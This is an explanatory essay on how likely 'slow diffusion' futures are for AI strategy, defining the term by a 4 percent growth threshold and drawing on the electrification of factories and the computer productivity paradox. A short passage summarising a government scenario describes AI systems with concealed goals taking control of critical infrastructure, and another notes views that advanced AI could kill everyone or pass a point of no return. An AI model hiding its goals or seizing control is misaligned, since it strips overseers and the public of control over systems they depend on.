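# How much probability AI strategy should give to slow diffusion worlds

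## What a slow diffusion world is

A slow diffusion world is a possible future in which highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) exists but the economy changes only gradually, as economies did after electricity, computers and the internet. "Highly capable" here means able to do most cognitive work as well, as cheaply and as reliably as people. Some researchers expect such AI to push economic growth to unprecedented rates within a few years. Others expect decades of adjustment, with growth at rates that were ordinary in the 1960s.

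The disagreement matters to anyone allocating money and staff to AI safety (work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm) or AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use them). Forethought's essay *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that if AI has modest effects until a breakthrough produces systems far beyond human ability, governments and companies will look much as they do now when those systems appear, and preparing to automate safety research deserves priority. If AI speeds up the whole economy first, quite different groups may hold power by the time the most capable systems arrive, and legal frameworks for AI agents become more urgent. Someone choosing between these kinds of work needs a probability for each future and an estimate of how much good the work would do there, since there may be little to improve in a likely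 future.

### From invention to diffusion

The vocabulary comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Invention is the development of a new method, such as the large language model, which learns to produce text from vast amounts of writing. Innovation is the development of a product that uses the method, such as a tool that drafts contracts. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law.

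These stages can run at very different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications in which institutions predict how individuals will behave, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most still use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. These applications involve high-stakes decisions, where safety concerns and regulators slow adoption, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary office work.

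Electricity and the internet are general purpose technologies, meaning that they are widely used, keep improving, and lead to further inventions in many industries. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they put it in this category, and they do not mean that its effects will be small. Earlier general purpose technologies took decades to go from a first usable form to an effect on the whole economy, a delay called the diffusion lag. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They present this as their median outcome and do not give it a probability.

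*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute RAND, divides the process differently, into the existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects, so a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. One survey of AI researchers it cites gives a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, but it still shows how much a forecast can depend on which stage it covers.

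### A definition with a number in it

A slow diffusion world is a future in which highly capable AI exists, but for at least ten years afterwards US output grows on average by no more than about 4 percent a year, the pace of the postwar boom. In a fast diffusion world, growth rises above that pace within ten years. The definition uses average growth because one strong year after a recession can happen with or without AI.

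The ten years start only when AI is as cheap and reliable as people. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The ten years would not start with that system, because people are cheaper. They had also not started by June 2026, if the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is right that AI systems surpassed experts only in certain domains at that time.

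A slow diffusion world can be one where highly capable AI exists and most workers use it every day, but output growth does not change. The number of users shows little about how deeply they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. The figures are old, but they illustrate the gap between the number of users and the hours of use. Output growth captures some of that depth, but using it as a measure stretches the word "diffusion" to mean more than the spread of use.

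If only one industry grows fast, whether the world still counts as slow diffusion depends on that industry's size and prices. Suppose an industry with 5 percent of national spending grows by 30 percent a year while everything else grows by 2 percent. The whole economy then grows by 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.4 percent, which is still slow diffusion. If the industry's prices fall fast enough to keep its share of spending at 5 percent, growth stays at 3.4 percent. If its prices hold steady, its share rises and the economy's growth averages more than 6 percent a year over a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect prices to fall because, they argue, the value of a task tends to drop relative to human labour once machines do it.

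The hardest case is one in which growth stays the same while many people leave the workforce. If output grows by 2 percent a year while the number of workers falls by a fifth over ten years, output per worker rises by about 4.3 percent a year. AI may then have transformed production even though total output is growing at its usual rate. The definition counts this as a slow diffusion world, but that label poorly describes what happened to the people who lost their jobs. The Government Office for Science met the same problem when it revised its scenarios, and it separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. Anyone planning for unemployment has to watch employment figures as well as growth.

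### Moving the threshold and the window

The choice of 4 percent falls between two growth scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that mark the ends of the debate. The modest scenario draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates imply that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year to a historical growth trend in world output of 2.07 percent. The explosive scenario follows the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests growth of 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade.

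| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (trend plus Acemoglu's boost) | 32 years | 1.24 |
| 4% (the threshold) | 17.7 years | 1.48 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.59 |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner) | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

No sensible threshold reclassifies the top or bottom row, but the choice of threshold does affect the futures in between. With a threshold of 3 percent, a boost of one and a half points a year would be enough for fast diffusion. With a threshold of 10 percent, an economy that more than doubled in a decade could still count as slow, and the comparison with electricity would lose its meaning. A higher threshold always makes slow diffusion more probable, so two forecasters may give different probabilities only because they use different thresholds. Acemoglu's figure estimates what AI will add over a decade without assuming that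 AI becomes highly capable, so it illustrates slow growth but is weak evidence for slow diffusion as defined here.

A longer window makes slow diffusion a more demanding claim and so a less probable one. If growth takes off seven years after highly capable AI arrives, that is a slow diffusion world under a five-year window but can be a fast one under a ten-year window. Ten years has some practical basis, because Sarma and colleagues note that unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work to build.

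Some futures fit the definition badly whatever numbers it uses. Nine years of 2 percent growth followed by one of 20 percent average 3.7 percent, which counts as slow under the definition but would not feel slow to people living in the tenth year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expects growth of about 5 percent a year until it does, according to a remark quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. If everyone died soon after highly capable AI arrived, there would be no decade of growth to average.

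### Slow capability progress and gradual takeoff

People often confuse slow diffusion with slow capability progress, the view that highly capable AI is a long way off. Both imply modest growth for now, but for different reasons, and a forecaster can accept either one without the other.

Takeoff is the growth of AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it, and its speed has two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it by how long the growth in capability takes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it by economic growth, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins.

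Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff is a world of very fast diffusion. "Slow" in this definition describes a steady build-up, which has been normal historically. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and finds only two apparent cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took up to four times as long. Both were before 3000 BC, a period with thin records, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this test.

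The two definitions can also classify the same events in opposite ways. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until it is nearly as large as everything else. Total output then appears to jump, even though the technology has progressed gradually throughout.

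Kokotajlo also objects that growth is a poor guide to AI risk, because what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, and this could come years before growth accelerates. His example is that European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, although world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. A reader replied with population estimates in which British growth had already reached 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, fast for the period, and Kokotajlo conceded that the example supports his argument less than it had seemed to. The general point still holds, since a political or military crisis could come before growth accelerates, so a slow diffusion world is not necessarily safe.

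### Four combinations

Capability and diffusion can each advance quickly or slowly, which gives four kinds of future. If capability advances slowly, highly capable AI may not exist for a long time. Until it does, the ten-year test does not apply, and "diffusion" refers to the spread of the weaker systems people have.

Take-Off, a scenario from the Government Office for Science, illustrates fast capability growth with fast diffusion. In it, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs arrive within years. Rivalry between the United States and China speeds up adoption, and AI systems with concealed goals come to control critical infrastructure.

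Slow capability with fast diffusion resembles Forethought's "turbocharged economy" path. AI systems gradually take on more ambitious tasks and raise growth in many sectors, research speeds up but still needs people, and societies learn by trial and error to manage AI agents. The British scenario Open Frontier is similar but milder, with significant adoption and only a modest economic gain, so it would probably fall short of 4 percent.

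When both are slow, the result resembles the British scenario Slow Burn. A market correction hits in 2028, progress then slows because computing power and good data are scarce, and organisations give AI little autonomy. The Government Office for Science suggests that if these obstacles persist, AI's economic legacy by 2040 could resemble that of information technology in the 1990s. Growth figures might look the same in Slow Burn as in a slow diffusion world, but in Slow Burn the AI cannot yet do the work, and a later breakthrough could catch institutions unprepared.

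That leaves fast capability with slow diffusion, the combination that matters most for AI strategy. An AI company's systems might automate most of its research within a year or two while hospitals, courts and building firms changed little. Forethought's "silent intelligence explosion" begins this way, but it would become a slow diffusion world only if the economy stayed calm for ten years after highly capable AI arrived. None of the five British scenarios pairs high capability with low adoption, though the Government Office for Science accepts that this could happen, for example if developers restrict access or if legal and cultural barriers persist. Sarma and colleagues report that some analysts find this combination especially worrying because outsiders would see little of what the systems could do until a company deployed them.

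### The economic skeptics

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three idealised types, whose positions real people often mix. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to deliver human-level AI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think today's methods need substantial additions or replacement, and give dates from the 2030s to beyond 2050. "Economic skeptics" may agree with the maximalists about the technology, but they expect regulation, the cost of reorganising firms and public resistance to delay economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

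Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the RAND review cites for this position, hold a stronger version of it. They also reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. Their case for slow diffusion does not depend on those views. They argue that even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast, the speed at which people and organisations change would still limit diffusion.

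Those who expect fast diffusion dispute this step. They argue that highly capable AI, unlike electric motors, could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay its own deployment. If so, the long lags of earlier technologies are weak evidence about AI. Sarma and colleagues found that the evidence available in early 2026 fitted both views, because rapid uptake suggested low barriers while national statistics showed no clear effect. They think the dispute may remain unresolved until people can observe much more capable systems facing real obstacles.

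## Why electricity took forty years to raise factory productivity

Much of the argument about long lags goes back to the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used this case in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. Yet total factor productivity in manufacturing, the output per unit of labour and capital combined, did not begin to grow rapidly until after 1919.

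### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the energy researcher Warren Devine used engineers' journals of the time to reconstruct how factories electrified. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned a metal shaft that ran the length of the ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a shaft broke, a room or even the whole factory stopped.

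The first electric factories replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a Connecticut textile mill that the engineer F. B. Crocker visited in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver. Small workshops gained too, because a small steam engine burned about five times as much coal per unit of power as a large one. But the shafts wasted as much power as before, and the machines stood in the same rows. Large plants without cheap water power nearby had little reason to switch, since a big steam engine still cost less to run.

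In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, had 43 motors in about 40 workshops. Managers could stop one shop while the others worked, and a breakdown affected only one group. Many firms also paid less for fire insurance, because belts no longer passed through holes in the floors. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward with long shafts. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But within each group, belts still slipped, shafts still blocked light and overhead cranes, and adding machines often meant rearranging the old ones.

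The last step put a motor on each machine. Factories could then line up machines in the order of the work, move them at will, run cranes anywhere overhead and control the speed of each tool. Individual motors usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. They needed five to seven times as much total capacity, because each motor had to cover its own machine's peak load. Installing them did not by itself reorganise the factory, and most machine tools still came with pulleys for belts.

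The main gain from electric drive was higher output, not the coal savings that salesmen first promised. Energy made up 0.5 to 3 percent of production cost, so cutting it by a quarter lowered total cost by less than 1 percent. Crocker reported in 1901 that electric drive often gave a factory 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Producing 25 percent more with the same inputs cuts the cost of labour and capital per unit by a fifth. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. Such reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate what an average factory gained.

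### The timing and size of the rise

Engineers therefore knew the main advantages of electric drive by about 1900. The figures below come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour of labour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
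| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.1 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.6 percent a year in the following decade. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years and then rose by half. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year in 1909–19 and 5.3 percent a year in 1919–29. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. In the exception, transport equipment, productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

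Even so, the 1920s would fall on the slow side of a 4 percent threshold for output growth. Devine's figures imply that US national output grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1930, down from 4.8 percent between 1900 and 1910, when immigration was expanding the workforce. The Depression had begun by 1930, which lowers the later figure. But manufacturing was only part of the economy, and total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose by 22 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year.

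### What held factories back

David and Wright attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to old plant that still worked. An owner with a paid-for steam engine compared its running cost with the full cost of a new system, and keeping the engine was often cheaper. Devine found that electric utilities had more success with firms putting up new factories than with firms that already generated their own electricity. One Maine shoe factory was still turning its shafts with motors in 1962. Japan's experience fits this explanation. Many of its small workshops had never installed steam engines and so had less to scrap, and by 1930 its shift to electric power was more complete than the American one.

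Power was also expensive at first. Utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms around 1914 to 1917, as they built large central stations and linked them into regional networks. State regulation helped by largely freeing utilities from the control of town governments and making it easier for them to raise capital. Factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of that capacity. Still, electric drive had already grown from 5 to 25 percent of factories' total drive capacity between 1899 and 1909, mostly on power the factories generated. High utility prices therefore slowed adoption, especially among small firms that could not afford a generator, but did not prevent it.

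Factories also needed different buildings to get the full gain from putting a motor on each machine. Older factories had several floors, with walls strong enough to carry the shafting. The new layout worked best on a single storey, where materials could move in a line from one machine to the next, and many firms built such plants only when investment picked up in the 1920s. David and Wright report that the capital needed per unit of output rose in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909 but fell in 15 of them during the 1920s, and that the fall was associated with electrification. Savings from new buildings could explain this pattern, but so could firms running their existing machines for more of the day.

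The evidence for a shortage of people who understood the new layout is less direct. Engineers argued about group drive and individual motors at technical meetings from 1895 to 1904, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought the choice was difficult without knowing all the operating conditions. Toolmakers were also slow to adapt. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their product line for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook described building the motor into the machine as a trend. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation free of charge, which suggests that its customers could not easily have done this work themselves.

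Some of the delay may have been due to the First World War, which David and Wright think held back factory investment and left more catching up for the 1920s. In Japan, where the timing of electrification was otherwise similar, manufacturing productivity growth rose more gently, from 2.2 percent a year in 1908–20 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s.

### How much of the surge came from electricity

If electrification caused the American surge, other countries that electrified should have had one too. David and Wright found a similar pattern in Britain, where total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–37. As in the United States, factories needed less capital per unit of output, and this was true in every manufacturing group. The timing also fits the price of power. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board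 only in 1926, most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and productivity grew faster after 1929 than before. British factories then caught up quickly, presumably because they could copy what the Americans had learned, and by the late 1930s they were about as electrified as American ones.

The comparison is much less helpful in explaining the size of the gain, since American productivity growth peaked at 5.3 percent a year, nearly three times the British rate. Britain had lost export markets and kept the pound overvalued in the 1920s, which may explain part of the gap. David and Wright also point to American wages. After war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages in the 1920s were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and had more reason to save labour. But British manufacturers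 faced a similar rise in labour costs, so this alone cannot account for the difference. David and Wright suggest that American firms had longer experience of high wages and that American high schools produced workers better suited to the new factories.

David tied only about half of the American acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity, and that estimate is a statistical association. In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) separated the long-run trend in output per hour from the business cycle. They concluded that American growth accelerated between 1906 and 1924, by about one percentage point a year, and then stayed at the higher rate. On their account, much of the 1920s boom was cyclical. If so, the lag from the first electric factory to the start of the acceleration would be closer to 25 years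 than 40.

Ristuccia and Solomou still found that faster growth accompanied the spread of electricity in the United States, Britain and Japan, but not in Germany. German output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1925 and 1938, no faster than in its best periods before the war, and never made up the ground lost between 1913 and 1925. Cheap motors evidently did not guarantee a surge in productivity after such a shock.

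Recent work on individual places and firms challenges the idea that factories waited decades for a payoff after they electrified. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, used data on industries in each US county from 1890 to 1940. They compared industries that had needed a lot of energy before electricity with industries that had not, in counties near to and far from early hydroelectric plants. Distance from a plant affected access to cheap electricity, so the comparison helps separate the effect of electricity from the tendency of thriving firms to adopt it. They found that output per worker rose quickly after electrification and the gains lasted, and that investment and reorganisation soon followed. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, likewise found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised productivity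 and output relative to those who did not.

These findings are consistent with a long national lag. If each factory became more productive soon after it electrified, but factories electrified at very different dates, total productivity would still have risen slowly. Most of the delay would then have come from when firms decided to adopt electricity, which weakens the view that they spent decades learning to use motors they already had. The full gains from redesigning a factory may still have taken longer than the first ones.

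### Which causes would apply to software

David cautioned that computers are not dynamos, and the electric lag was not typical even among power sources. When American factories moved from water to steam, they kept their shafts and belts, and Devine notes that they made no comparable changes to layout. The lag seems to have depended on how much else had to change. David lists new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, property law and regulation among the things a new general purpose technology requires, and says that putting them in place typically takes decades (*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, 2000). While firms make these investments, productivity statistics may also understate what they are achieving, which is the idea behind the productivity J-curve.

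Some of the causes that slowed electrification matter little for software. An office with an internet connection can start using an AI service at once, without scrapping machinery or putting up a new building. Old databases and procedures are partly like the old shafts, since replacing them costs money while they still work. Where AI has to act through physical equipment, as in a warehouse or on a building site, the causes that slowed electrification apply roughly as they did in factories.

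The forty years are counted from the first crude motors, before power was cheap. Highly capable AI is by definition already as cheap and reliable as people, so its nearest equivalent in the history of electricity is the cheap utility power of about 1914 to 1917. The productivity surge began within roughly five years of that. Applying the full forty years to highly capable AI therefore includes a period that the definition leaves out. Five years is probably too short, however, because by 1917 factories had already spent two decades learning from group drive. A comparable head start for AI would have to come from firms' experience with today's weaker systems.

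American employers in the 1920s also reorganised because labour was scarce and expensive. AI that does most cognitive work could make labour less scarce, which would weaken that reason to reorganise, although the savings from replacing staff would be another strong reason.

Of the causes of electricity's delay, the need for new ways of working applies most directly to AI. A firm that gives its staff an AI assistant but keeps every form, meeting and approval as before resembles the Connecticut mill that put a motor in the basement and left 1,200 looms on the old shafts. Those who expect fast diffusion argue that highly capable AI can smooth its own deployment. If so, it could do the planning, as Detroit Edison's engineers did for their customers, and expertise would no longer be scarce. Managers would still have to agree to the plan, which for some would mean abolishing their own departments.

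## Computers, the internet and the late arrival of productivity gains

Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, and for years offices seemed to be repeating the pattern with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had been using computers for about twenty years, yet output per hour was growing at less than half its earlier pace. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Computers are a closer precedent for AI than electric motors are, since computers and AI both handle information and are used heavily in offices.

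### The American record

David traced the slowdown in private business outside farming, where output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1972, 1.3 percent between 1972 and 1988, and 0.8 percent between 1988 and 1996. Total factor productivity, which had grown by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, barely grew between 1966 and 1989. The oil shocks and recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s could have caused a temporary dip, but the slowdown deepened after they had passed.

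Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the economist Chad Syverson puts it at nearly 3.0 percent a year between 1995 and 2004. It then fell to just above 1.5 percent a year between 2004 and 2012, about the same as in the two decades before the boom (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel 2013, *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*). David's figures for those two decades are lower, presumably because statisticians later revised the data. Growth slowed in other rich countries too. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD members.

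| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 3.1% | David |
| 1974–95 | about 1.5% | Byrne and colleagues |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0% | Syverson |
| 2004–12 | just above 1.5% | Byrne and colleagues |
| 2010s | about 1.5% | Syverson |

A repeat of the 1995–2004 boom after highly capable AI arrives would probably still be a slow diffusion world. Output growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. With productivity rising by 3 percent a year, output growth would exceed the 4 percent threshold only if hours grew by more than 1 percent a year, which may well not happen in an ageing country.

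### How much of the boom came from information technology

Economists usually divide growth among its causes by growth accounting, in which a type of capital contributes its share of national income multiplied by its growth rate. The economist Daniel Sichel used this method to show why computers had made so little difference by the early 1990s. According to estimates David cites, between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of national income and grew by 17 percent a year, while software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. Together they added 0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year to growth.

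Businesses kept buying computers, and by the late 1990s the contribution to growth was much larger. Output per hour grew 1.04 percentage points a year faster in 1996–99 than in 1991–95, according to a breakdown by Stephen Oliner and Sichel published by the San Francisco Fed (2001), a regional branch of the US central bank. Businesses' greater use of information technology (IT) accounted for 0.45 points of the rise and more efficient production of IT equipment for 0.37, together about four fifths of the total.

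The 0.37 points came from the industries that made chips, computers, software and communications equipment. According to Byrne and colleagues, these industries always produced less than 7 percent of business output. Their gains did not depend on other industries changing how they worked. Only the 0.45 points reflect the spread of computers through the rest of the economy.

After 2004, the combined contribution of making and using IT to growth in output per hour fell to 0.64 percentage points a year. That was still more than a third of the total, and only slightly less than IT contributed between 1974 and 1995. By this estimate, computers and communications equipment were already raising productivity when Solow made his remark, and the slow growth came from the rest of the economy.

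Growth accounting assumes that a dollar of computer equipment earns the same return as a dollar of any other capital. If computers earn much more once a firm has reorganised around them, the extra is counted as general efficiency. Something like this seems to have happened after 2000. Demand for IT equipment fell sharply and the contributions from making and using it declined, yet productivity growth stayed high until about 2004. Firms may have been benefiting from changes they had made in the 1990s.

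### What firms gained, and when

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Computing Productivity*, looked for returns to computers in about 600 large American companies between 1987 and 1994. Together the companies produced about 15 percent of US output, and a market research company had valued their computers machine by machine. Brynjolfsson and Hitt calculated how much of each company's growth its labour and ordinary capital could not explain, then compared this with the growth in its stock of computers over intervals of one to seven years.

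A company that increased its computers by 10 percent produced about 0.1 percent more over one year. Computers accounted for about 1 percent of the value of output, so this was roughly the return on an ordinary investment. Over five to seven years, the same increase was associated with 0.2 to 0.3 percent more output, and a second method gave 0.44 percent over seven years. In the published version, which covers 527 firms, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) estimated that the long-run contribution was up to five times the short-run one.

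Their explanation is that computers pay off fully only after a firm has changed its procedures, training and lines of authority, which takes years. One wholesaler they describe installed a computerised inventory system, changed how it handled stock, and then raised its total factor productivity by more than 9 percent a quarter. The payoff from research and development spending did not rise similarly over longer intervals, which makes it less likely that the pattern simply reflects innovative firms doing well.

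The rising payoff is still only indirect evidence of reorganisation. The computer figures left out software and technical staff, so hardware would look more productive than it was if firms that bought more of it also spent more on those. Brynjolfsson and Hitt also tried to rule out that success led firms to buy computers, but they admitted that their method was far from ideal. The best-known direct study of computers and workplace organisation, which Timothy Bresnahan published with Brynjolfsson and Hitt in 2002, drew its main estimates from only about 250 firms. *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, which uses data on 6,542 workplaces, points out that firm-level figures hide differences between workplaces within a firm.

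Five to seven years is much shorter than the delay in the national figures. The first personal computers for business appeared in the early 1980s, but national productivity did not accelerate until the mid-1990s. As with electric motors, much of the delay came before a typical firm had invested heavily.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. If a company pays staff to put up an office building, accountants record the building as output. If it pays them to redesign how the company works, accountants record the wages but no output, even though the new way of working may be just as valuable. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this makes measured productivity fall below its true value early in the life of a general purpose technology and rise above it later.

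Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year, and it moves five of them to redesigning its work. Recorded output falls to 95 units and recorded productivity falls by 5 percent, although the firm has also built an asset worth 5 units, so its true output is still 100. The next year all 100 workers return to production. If the redesign yields a fifth of its value that year, enough to cover a 10 percent return and 10 percent wear, output is 101 and recorded productivity rises by 6.3 percent. Because the firm has the same workers as at the start and no new equipment on its books, the extra unit looks like an unexplained productivity gain.

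Most firms would need more than a year to finish the redesign. If the five workers stay on it permanently, and the rates of return and wear do not change, the figures over time are as follows.

| Year | Redesign assets at start of year | Recorded output | Output including new assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 96.0 | 101.0 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 98.4 | 103.4 |
| 8 | 26.1 | 100.2 | 105.2 |
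| 15 | 38.6 | 102.7 | 107.7 |
| Long run | 50.0 | 105.0 | 110.0 |

Recorded output stays below its starting level for seven years and then passes it, which gives the curve its J shape. In their earlier draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) express the error in measured productivity growth as the difference between two terms:

measured growth − true growth = (R / Y) × g(K) − (I / Y) × g(I)

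Y is recorded output, K is the stock of uncounted assets, R is what those assets earn in a year, I is the year's uncounted investment, and g means "the growth rate of". Each term is the year's change in R or I, divided by output. In the firm's first year, I rises from 0 to 5, so measured growth is 5 points too low. In the second year, I stays at 5 and R rises from 0 to 1, so measured growth is about 1 point too high. The error in growth disappears once R and I stop changing.

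A technology can therefore need a great deal of uncounted investment without distorting measured productivity growth. In the draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little distortion from corporate research and development, where companies had invested steadily for decades, but a large error from software, where investment was still accelerating. In the published article, they estimate that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure, after adjusting for the uncounted assets accompanying computer hardware and software.

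That estimate depends on how much uncounted investment accompanies each dollar of IT. The draft assumes about $10, based on an earlier finding that each dollar of computer capital was associated with roughly $12 of a company's stock market value. The $12 figure is uncertain, with a standard error of $4, and using it this way assumes that investors valued these companies correctly. If the uncounted investment is smaller, so is the correction.

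The J-curve also affects whether recorded growth crosses the 4 percent threshold. If uncounted investment rose from nothing to 5 percent of US output over the ten years after highly capable AI arrived, recorded output growth would be about half a percentage point a year too low. Recorded growth could then be 3.7 percent when true growth was above 4 percent. An error of this size could change the classification of a borderline future, but it could not bring recorded growth below 4 percent if true growth were 10 percent.

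### What the internet added

The internet spread quickly because it used equipment that people already had. A household with a telephone line and a personal computer needed only a modem and a subscription to get online, whereas factories had often needed rebuilding to use electricity. But quick adoption did not bring equally quick gains in every industry. In *Productivity (volume 3)*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh divided the American economy into four industries that produce IT, 17 that use it heavily and 23 others, and found that the first two groups accounted for a disproportionate share of the resurgence after 1995. Jorgenson (2015) reports in *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar US Economic Growth* that the IT-producing industries also generated a disproportionate share of productivity gains over the whole postwar period, but that most output growth came from adding more capital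 and labour.

A boom that rests on a few industries can also fade quickly. By 2012 the share of business output from making computer hardware, communications equipment and semiconductors had fallen more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000, largely because production had moved abroad. Byrne and colleagues thought in 2013 that the economy might be pausing between the era of the personal computer and an era of handheld devices and constant connection. They projected that output per hour would grow 1.8 percent a year, or about 2.5 percent in a more optimistic case. It grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, and there was no second boom even though most people in rich countries got smartphones during those years.

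### Delay, mismeasurement or a smaller revolution

David sorted explanations of the productivity paradox into three groups. Some economists thought the statistics had missed the gains, others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, and David thought the gains were real but would arrive only after a long transition. He was writing in January 2000, when the boom was still young and many economists suspected it was temporary.

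Mismeasurement certainly hid some gains. The wholesaler with the new inventory system stocked many more products while its total inventory hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at the total would have seen no improvement. Output is especially hard to measure in services, where computers were common. But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse, and the errors that Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute to computers became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. The errors do not explain the slowdown after 2004 either. In the 2018 draft, correcting for them raises productivity growth in both periods, but more before 2004, so the slowdown grows from 1.23 to 1.68 points a year.

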